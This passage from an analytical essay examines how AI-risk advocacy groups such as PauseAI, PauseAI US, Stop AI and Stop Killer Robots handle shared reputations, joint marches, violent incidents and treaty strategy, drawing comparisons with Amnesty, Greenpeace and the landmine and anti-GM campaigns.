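Several commenters who had their own objections to Elmore's conduct still rejected this reasoning. They argued that criticising someone's character is not violence and that campaigners sometimes need to say an executive cannot be trusted. One suggested that organisations should state only facts that anyone can check, such as that a company has abandoned a safety commitment, and leave conclusions about motives to individuals. A federation could apply that rule fairly consistently, and much more easily than a ban on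 attacking people's character, because chapters would struggle to agree on what counts as an attack.

PauseAI could not discipline PauseAI US through its brand licence, because the American organisation is outside the federation. It could have corrected its website earlier, stated its own standards when people first complained, and negotiated over the name. One commenter suggested that a funder broker a deal in which Elmore would start a new organisation and exchange the PauseAI US name for a more combative one. PauseAI may have tried something similar in private.

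The break also has drawbacks. PauseAI US sends volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, and PauseAI has no comparable organisation in the United States. PauseAI told its American supporters that it looked forward to building more with them, but the person who shared the email still found the situation confusing for volunteers and newcomers.

### Marching with other causes

A joint march can connect groups with different names and aims, though usually for only a day. Three London marches in 2026 allow a rough comparison of joint and separate protests.

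| Date | Organisers | Main demand | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | A pause | About 300 |
| 21 November | PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI until it is verifiably safe and under democratic control | Hundreds, or about 1,000 by PauseAI's account |
| 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Government controls on AI and the growth of data centres | Hundreds |

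In February the marchers went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes report that newspapers in several countries later used pictures of placards demanding a pause to illustrate general articles about public concern over AI. PauseAI's demand therefore reached many more people than the march did.

By the end of the year the two groups were organising separate marches. The only detailed report of both is Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, published by a small AI news site. According to the report, PauseAI described the November rally as its largest. The December march went from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

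In its invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objected to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups. It called for democratic oversight and regulation. The invitation did not mention extinction or a pause. People could choose to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

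If PauseAI's figure is right, its own rally drew about three times as many people as the joint march. But public concern about AI had risen sharply in September, so the larger crowd is weak evidence that PauseAI does better alone. Neither group appears to have explained publicly why they marched separately.

The case for joint marches is that someone who fears mass surveillance or the concentration of power might support a pause without believing that AI could kill everyone. Staying apart also protects PauseAI less than it might hope, because journalists group the causes together anyway. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* opens with a PauseAI volunteer who thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, then moves on to job cuts, artists' unpaid work and data centres' electricity use.

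Joint marches can also make a cause look partisan. PauseAI wants language and partners acceptable across mainstream politics, and a march with climate and anti-racist blocs may look left-wing to conservatives. The danger may be smaller than PauseAI thinks, according to *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), which argues that partisan support does not damage a cause that is already popular. For instance, when Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users agreed with him while saying they disliked him. The essay's few examples all come from American politics and concern politicians' positions rather than protest coalitions.

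Da Rui and Fournes want to keep their distance from general anti-AI sentiment. They worry that the public will come to see PauseAI as opposed to technology itself, and they think that impression would be slow to reverse. They also say that parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents, and PauseAI would share that reputation if it joined those opponents.

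Many of the December marchers, like some supporters of Freeze AI, might also drop out once a government tightened planning rules for data centres. A march with one agreed demand limits this risk because the groups don't promise to support each other's wider programmes. PauseAI would still have to state its own reason for the demand. According to one attendee, its speaker in February failed to do this.

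### Stop AI and the attacks on OpenAI

Stop AI, a small San Francisco group, grew partly out of a disagreement within PauseAI. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in nonviolent protests. Elmore told Goldman that she had removed them over this. They started Stop AI in 2024. The following February, police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

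In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It condemned his actions and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

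PauseAI US responded to the lockdown by saying it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI later named. Both statements can be true if the protest came before Stop AI existed, but a reader who learned of it afterwards might easily think PauseAI US had been evasive.

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. The 20-year-old suspect allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined the group's public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had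 held no role in the group and attended no events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack.

The suspect had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped taking part when somebody told him it would.

Critics blamed the movement's message as well as its membership checks. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic claims about AI can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argued that organised campaigns give frightened people peaceful work and contact with others who can urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigns for regulation or a pause with groups that want to use violence to destroy technology. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign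 groups.

Two incidents are too few to show whether campaigns about extinction make violence more or less likely overall, but they do show that a group's factual claims, as well as its tactics, can affect other groups. PauseAI can expel a member who threatens somebody, but it could hardly withdraw the claim that AI might kill everyone, because that claim is the reason it exists.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

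Some of Elmore's defenders cited the radical flank effect, but the Copenhagen summit offered only mixed evidence for it. Experiments and surveys about other causes provide better evidence.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

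Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. Social Change Lab, where several of the researchers worked, had earlier reported from the same survey that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% before the protests to 52.9% afterwards, a net change of about 37 people in a sample of this size.

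The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else that week could have affected both awareness and support. The experiments avoided that problem, but they measured what people thought soon after reading a short description. Both studies also concerned the general public, so they give little basis for predicting whether a legislator will still meet a moderate campaigner or whether a company's safety researcher will still share evidence.

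Neither study tested moral criticism of named individuals, so neither is good evidence for Elmore's approach. The effect also depends on the audience telling the groups apart. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth have different names and reputations, so one can look moderate beside the other. When two organisations are both called PauseAI, people may attribute the harsher one's conduct to both. If confrontation helps moderates, it would probably help PauseAI more if the confrontational group used another name.

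#### Why violence is a separate case

Using these findings to excuse violence would be a serious mistake. Blocking a company's doors inconveniences people and may be illegal, but firebombing a home can kill someone. Nobody should treat an attack as a tactic whose benefits might outweigh its harm.

The research does not support violence on practical grounds either. Just Stop Oil's motorway protests were nonviolent. Simpson and colleagues included property destruction and violence among the radical tactics they studied, but a survey question about a moderate group cannot measure what happens after a real attack, when police may investigate peaceful organisers, frightened volunteers may leave, and officials may refuse further meetings.

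Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not generally improve a campaign's chances of success, and tended to reduce participation in it. The comparison with AI risk groups is inexact, because they want new laws and a treaty, not a change of regime. But they depend even more than those campaigns did on officials who can refuse to meet them.

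### Disclaimers, expulsions and names

A disclaimer is the easiest response, and it works best when it contains facts that a reporter can check. PauseAI's account of the suspect's 34 messages was much more useful than a general statement opposing violence would have been. But many people will see only a headline, and Fortune's headline named Pause AI and Stop AI together. A disclaimer also fails if the group's own website contradicts it, as PauseAI's website did in the case of PauseAI US.

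Expelling people makes responsibility clearer, especially before a crisis. Because Elmore had removed Stop AI's founders, PauseAI US could truthfully say in 2025 that the two groups did not work together. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also quickly parted with its new director of public engagement after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the danger.

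However, expelled members can continue elsewhere with fewer people to restrain them. PauseAI warned after the attack that individuals acting without a community are more dangerous. A group should expel anyone who advocates violence and tell the authorities about credible threats. But it could keep members who want nonviolent civil disobedience, on condition that they take no illegal action in its name, or help them found a clearly separate organisation with agreed limits.

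A group can withdraw its name only from units that use it with permission. Amnesty could stop its Israeli section from using its name, and PauseAI can do the same to its own chapters. This would not have helped with Stop AI, which chose its own name and shared only a cause and some former members with PauseAI.

PauseAI's remaining option is to change its own name, which would not require Elmore's agreement. One commenter said they would probably have done so in PauseAI's place. Another worried that this would reward PauseAI US by leaving it the name, and a third thought PauseAI US might simply run out of money.

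If PauseAI changed its name, each of its more than fifteen national chapters would need new banners and accounts, and would lose some of its recognition among journalists and politicians. PauseAI would also need the chapters' cooperation, because it does not yet control all their websites and social media channels. If a few popular chapters kept the old name, the public would have even more organisations to confuse with one another. PauseAI should therefore get the chapters' agreement, and control of their websites and channels, before it announces a new name.

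## Which lessons from older movements carry over to AI risk groups?

The older movements are a better guide to what damages a shared reputation than to how a centre can control its chapters. Amnesty and Greenpeace built up their research staff, money and rules over decades. AI risk groups have little of these, and a few companies in two countries are developing the technology that worries them. Some of these differences strengthen the case for central decisions and others weaken it.

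### Years instead of decades

Greenpeace was a loose collection of groups for eight years before it set up an international body, and Friends of the Earth International spent several years negotiating a common vision. But Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI has to reach critical mass in two to three years. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let it build a large and effective movement in under two years.

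They also expect a treaty to depend on a surge of public interest after some triggering event, when chapters would have to contact politicians and journalists within days. Amnesty spent a month on its Ukraine press release without resolving its own staff's objections. A centre with far fewer people than Amnesty could not review every chapter's statements during such a surge, so short timelines favour local autonomy in day-to-day decisions.

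Short timelines make serious mistakes harder to recover from. Amnesty could commission two reviews after 2022 and rebuild trust over several years, but a movement that expects the decisive choices about AI to be made by the end of the decade may not have that long. It needs a few central rules, on violence for instance, and has to settle them before a crisis. If the forecasts are wrong and the campaign lasts for twenty years, chapters will probably also want votes and a right of appeal, which PauseAI's advisory council doesn't give them.

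### Forecasts instead of investigations

Amnesty's Secretariat can overrule a section on the facts partly because its own researchers interviewed the witnesses. No AI risk group has that kind of authority over its chapters. PauseAI's claim that AI will likely match human abilities within a decade relies on researchers and forecasters who disagree with one another, so a chapter that doubts the timeline can quote experts as eminent as those the centre prefers.

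Charlie Harrison, who has written two studies of protest against new technologies, commented online as charlieh943 that many AI researchers are themselves protesting. For that reason, Harrison suggested that the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops might be a less apt comparison than the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which researchers from the Manhattan Project started. The comparison helps only up to a point, because the atomic scientists were describing a weapon they had built and that had already destroyed two cities. AI researchers can describe today's systems from experience, but their claims about superintelligence are still forecasts that some colleagues dispute.

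An AI risk group's central office has less right than Amnesty's to tell chapters what is true, but more reason to control what they predict. Amnesty can correct a wrong finding in a single report, but if a chapter announces a date for superintelligence and the date passes, people everywhere may doubt the whole case for a pause. This is a reason for the central office to control a short list of forecasts, each with its source and a plain statement of its uncertainty. Chapters could still choose which experts to present to their own legislators.

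### What a small budget can enforce

National organisations paid Greenpeace International nearly €110 million in 2025, about 200 times what PauseAI spent in total between 2023 and mid-2026. PauseAI US has only three employees, according to its development director.

Greenpeace International can refuse a grant that an office needs to pay its staff, but PauseAI can withhold little from a self-funding chapter except its name, some software and advice. PauseAI also struggles to teach its message, because about 200 people apply to volunteer each month and da Rui and Fournes say newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in. A lack of money favours local autonomy, whatever rules the charter contains. Somebody has to explain each rule, check that chapters follow it and deal with those that don't, so a centre with a handful of staff can enforce only a few rules.

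A larger budget would give PauseAI's centre more control over the message. With about $3.5 million a year, it would increase its support for chapters roughly tenfold and hire senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU. Chapters would then have more to lose by defying the centre, and politicians would hear more of the message from the centre's own staff.

### Two countries and a few companies

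Governments violate human rights and factories pollute in every country, so each Amnesty section or Greenpeace office has something to change at home. But most AI risk chapters are in countries with no frontier developer. PauseAI has no authority over PauseAI US and no organised presence in China.

If an AI risk group gave its national chapters equal votes, as Amnesty does with its national entities, chapters in countries with very little influence over AI development could outvote the American one. Giving the American chapter more votes would solve that problem but would make a campaign for a worldwide treaty look like an American project.

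Geography also makes central control of money more valuable. A successful chapter wants to spend its next donation on more groups in its own country. Only a body that sees the whole movement is likely to conclude that an organiser in Tokyo would do more good than a fourth one in Paris. The differences between legislatures are still a reason to let each chapter decide what to ask for.

### A demand that may go out of date

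A campaign's demand on AI policy is surely more likely to become outdated than Amnesty's opposition to torture. If a demand has a 2% chance each year of ceasing to be the best policy, the chance that it is still the best after ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the yearly chance is 20%, the chance that it is still the best is 51% after three years and 11% after ten. These rates are invented, but AI policy is closer to the 20% case than opposition to torture is.

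PauseAI's 2024 request that countries stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 is already out of date. Companies have since released many such systems, so a chapter that repeated the request today would seem to want to undo two years of development as well as stop more.

Da Rui and Fournes are open to a better policy than a pause. Fournes adds that the people PauseAI organises could also support red lines, an international AI agency or ways to verify an agreement. But a movement that has recruited thousands of people to one demand cannot easily drop it, especially when the demand is in its name. The commenter from CeSIA wondered whether campaigns do better when their ultimate goal isn't in their name.

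Uncertainty is a reason to let chapters propose changes to a demand, although Wong advised centralising the power to propose as well as the power to enforce. Chapters deal with different legislatures and critics, so they are likely to notice different faults in the demand. The centre should still decide when to change it, because changing it one country at a time would give governments conflicting requests for months.

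### Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots is the closest precedent for a campaign with one AI treaty as its goal. It is a coalition against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. According to the coalition's *Steering Committee* page, Human Rights Watch coordinated it from 2012 to 2021. By the end of 2025, the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, and its *Annual Report 2025* sums up their common purpose as "1 shared goal".

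A steering committee of nine organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, sets the coalition's strategy. Under the *Membership Procedures* (2021), members pay no fees but must commit to working for a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. The committee can expel a member that misuses the logo or fundamentally changes its position on these weapons. A member therefore could not campaign against a treaty and stay in the coalition.

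Members have much more freedom in how they win support at home. In 2025 the Colombian campaign against landmines helped run a four-hour workshop for members of Congress and their staff. In Paraguay, the organisation TEDIC turned its office into a temporary museum about AI and automated violence and drew over 200 people. That year 41 parliamentarians from eight countries signed the coalition's pledge.

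The centre pays for some of this work. It had eight staff in 2021 and gave members $417,000 in small grants that year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024). In the last five months of 2025, its first as a financially independent body, it spent about 480,000 Swiss francs, a seventh of it on national programmes. Grants on this scale help willing members do more, but they would not force other members to comply.

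In 2025 the coalition responded to new technology by widening its mandate to cover AI systems that help soldiers choose targets, but it kept the treaty on autonomous weapons as its main objective. A federation of AI risk groups could likewise add new concerns while keeping its treaty demand, though each addition gives members one more subject to disagree about.

#### Results so far

In December 2025, 164 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for more work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The following August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked governments for one thing at the November conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: a mandate to negotiate. By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*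 (2026) noted that 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

The conference did not grant the mandate. The convention decides by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments gave themselves until 2028 to work out possible rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had met the same obstacle in 2021, when it accused a minority including the same two countries of holding the majority hostage.

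Message discipline may well have helped the coalition build a majority, since diplomats from dozens of countries heard the same request. But it could not overcome the consensus rule. AI risk groups would face some of the same opponents, who have even more reason to protect frontier AI than one class of weapon.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition is weaker evidence of what mass membership can achieve. It is active in more than 70 countries but reports just over 20,000 petition signatures. It works mainly through established organisations and diplomats, so its record cannot show whether a large movement of American voters would have changed the US government's position.

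### The landmine route

The campaign against landmines faced the same obstacle. In 1996 governments working under the same convention agreed only on modest limits. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a full ban outside the convention, and they agreed on a text about a year later. Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) credits the campaign's close work with small and medium-sized countries, work that earned it a share of the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries to take effect, so the United States, Russia and China could not stop it by staying out.

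Campaigners against autonomous weapons take encouragement from this history. Amnesty International UK (2020) told supporters, "Campaigns like this have won before!" after listing six military powers that had rejected proposals to prohibit or regulate these weapons.

A landmine treaty without the largest powers was worth having because each country that joined reduced the harm by itself. It destroyed its stock, laid no new mines and cleared its own fields. The danger from superintelligence is different. Suppose that American developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese developers, independently, a 5% chance. The total risk is

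1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 14.5%

If 150 countries without a frontier developer promise never to build superintelligence, the risk is still 14.5% unless their promise changes what happens in the United States or China.

The Netherlands and Taiwan could restrain frontier developers by refusing to sell the machines and chips they need. But the two governments would have to sacrifice far more than a landmine ban required. Each would damage its country's most valuable company, and Taiwan would also defy the country it most depends on for protection.

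Stigma might also influence countries that stay outside an AI treaty. Legal exports of landmines nearly stopped after the ban, even from countries that had not signed. But armies had other ways to defend a border, whereas a government that believes superintelligence would decide its economic and military future is unlikely to give it up out of embarrassment. ThePrint reports that several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. Members of an AI treaty without the United States or China would face similar pressure to leave from the start.

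The route could still be useful as a first stage. Willing countries could agree on a text and test inspection methods, so that the United States and China would have something ready to join. A movement with this plan would benefit from many chapters making the same request to their foreign ministries. One that relied on a direct deal between Washington and Beijing would have much less use for chapters elsewhere. A movement should decide which route it is taking before it spends heavily on either.

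### Crops, bombs and refrigerants

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for earlier technologies that people had restrained despite strong commercial or military reasons to continue. For each case, Harrison estimated the influence of protest as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them.

| Decision | Estimated influence of protest (percentage points) |
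|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

In the nuclear and CFC cases, Harrison credits protest with much more influence over national policy than over the international agreement that followed. This fits the experience of Stop Killer Robots, whose members helped win over many governments but did not get a treaty. It suggests that AI risk groups can realistically aim for national victories, but that a treaty requires much more.

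The estimates are rough personal judgements, made after two to five hours of research on each case. Harrison looked for cases where restraint had happened and protest might have contributed, so the table can't show how often protest fails. Harrison discloses having taken part in several AI protests.

Harrison's other study, *Go Mobilize?*, examines how Europe turned against GM crops. It is based on much more work, including 70–80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France, after the mad cow disease crisis, the arrival of the first GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly had no logical connection to GM food, but activists were ready when public attention shifted.

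EU politics favoured local campaigns, and a victory in one country made the next one easier. National governments could set their own rules, and from 1997 many banned crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more, which halted approvals until 2002. Companies facing different national laws came to prefer a common European law, even a strict one.

Harrison doubted that this would happen with AI. A European country could keep GM crops out of its own fields, but an AI developer that disliked Californian rules could move to Texas. American politics also seemed to favour business. Harrison cited a study in which corporate lobbyists in the United States got their way 89% of the time and citizens' groups did 40% of the time, but the two did about equally well in Europe.

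Events since 2023 have partly contradicted this pessimism. Illinois adopted audits that California and New York had not required, and California is now considering a limit on self-improving AI. American states appear to be building on each other's laws. But the laws in force mainly require companies to disclose and check what they do, which gives a developer little reason to leave. A cap on computing power would be a better test of Harrison's argument.

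The GM study also identified the lack of political allies as the main obstacle to a pause, since it was unclear whether any policymaker supported one. A pause now has some support in Congress, but no governing party in a country with a frontier developer has adopted the demand. Together, Harrison's studies support letting chapters pursue national laws and prepare for sudden events, but they give much less reason to hope that national laws will lead to a treaty.

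### The case against a mass movement

Some people who want to restrain AI think a mass movement is the wrong instrument. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal passed on an argument for negotiating behind the scenes, which came from a private group chat. According to this argument, a movement publicly creates a large amount of political will that companies or politicians can redirect, while private negotiations would give opponents less to capture. A redirected movement might produce a law that protects the leading companies from competitors or leaves China alone in the lead. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate American railways and which, critics say, the railways came to dominate.

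Another commenter replied that the example concerns a regulator, so it counts equally against laws that experts win in private. PauseAI replied that a precise demand makes it obvious when somebody has substituted a different one. The commenter from CeSIA thought that a public movement on AI was unavoidable, and that if PauseAI did not lead it, a group concerned with jobs or copyright would.

These replies work well against the suggestion that doing nothing would be safer, but less well against the case for private diplomacy. A negotiator who fails in private can try again, while a movement that has become partisan or hostile to technology may be impossible to change back. But a private agreement has few defenders if a new government wants to abandon it.

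Other sceptics prefer expert lobbying. The CeSIA commenter suspected that people with White House contacts have far more leverage than a movement, and pointed out that a poll can show legislators what voters think without local chapters. Fournes accepted that persuading someone at the top achieves more when it works. But he argued that such people are hard to influence and that the industry already spends heavily on them, while few campaigners work on the levels below. He gave no figures for what either approach achieves per dollar.

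A poll also cannot show whether voters care enough to act. A movement's main contribution is to show that they do, which matters only if legislators would otherwise hesitate. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing. They are probably right, but this shows that an AI moratorium would be harder to achieve, not that a movement could achieve it.

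Kazakhstan's experience suggests that expert lobbying and public protest can help with different decisions. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov began protesting against Soviet nuclear tests there, and Harrison reports that it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned tests. After independence the country still had a large nuclear arsenal, which protesters could not have dismantled. American and Soviet experts had meanwhile persuaded two US senators to create a programme that paid for removing such weapons and supplied the technical help.

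If AI risk groups want to combine the two approaches, their lobbyists must be able to tell a government what the movement would accept. One commenter advised PauseAI to make it very clear to outsiders who has authority to state its demands. PauseAI's German chapter already refers politicians to a single lobbyist. In an international negotiation, the whole federation would need someone in that role, because a minister who makes a concession will want to know that it satisfies more than one chapter.
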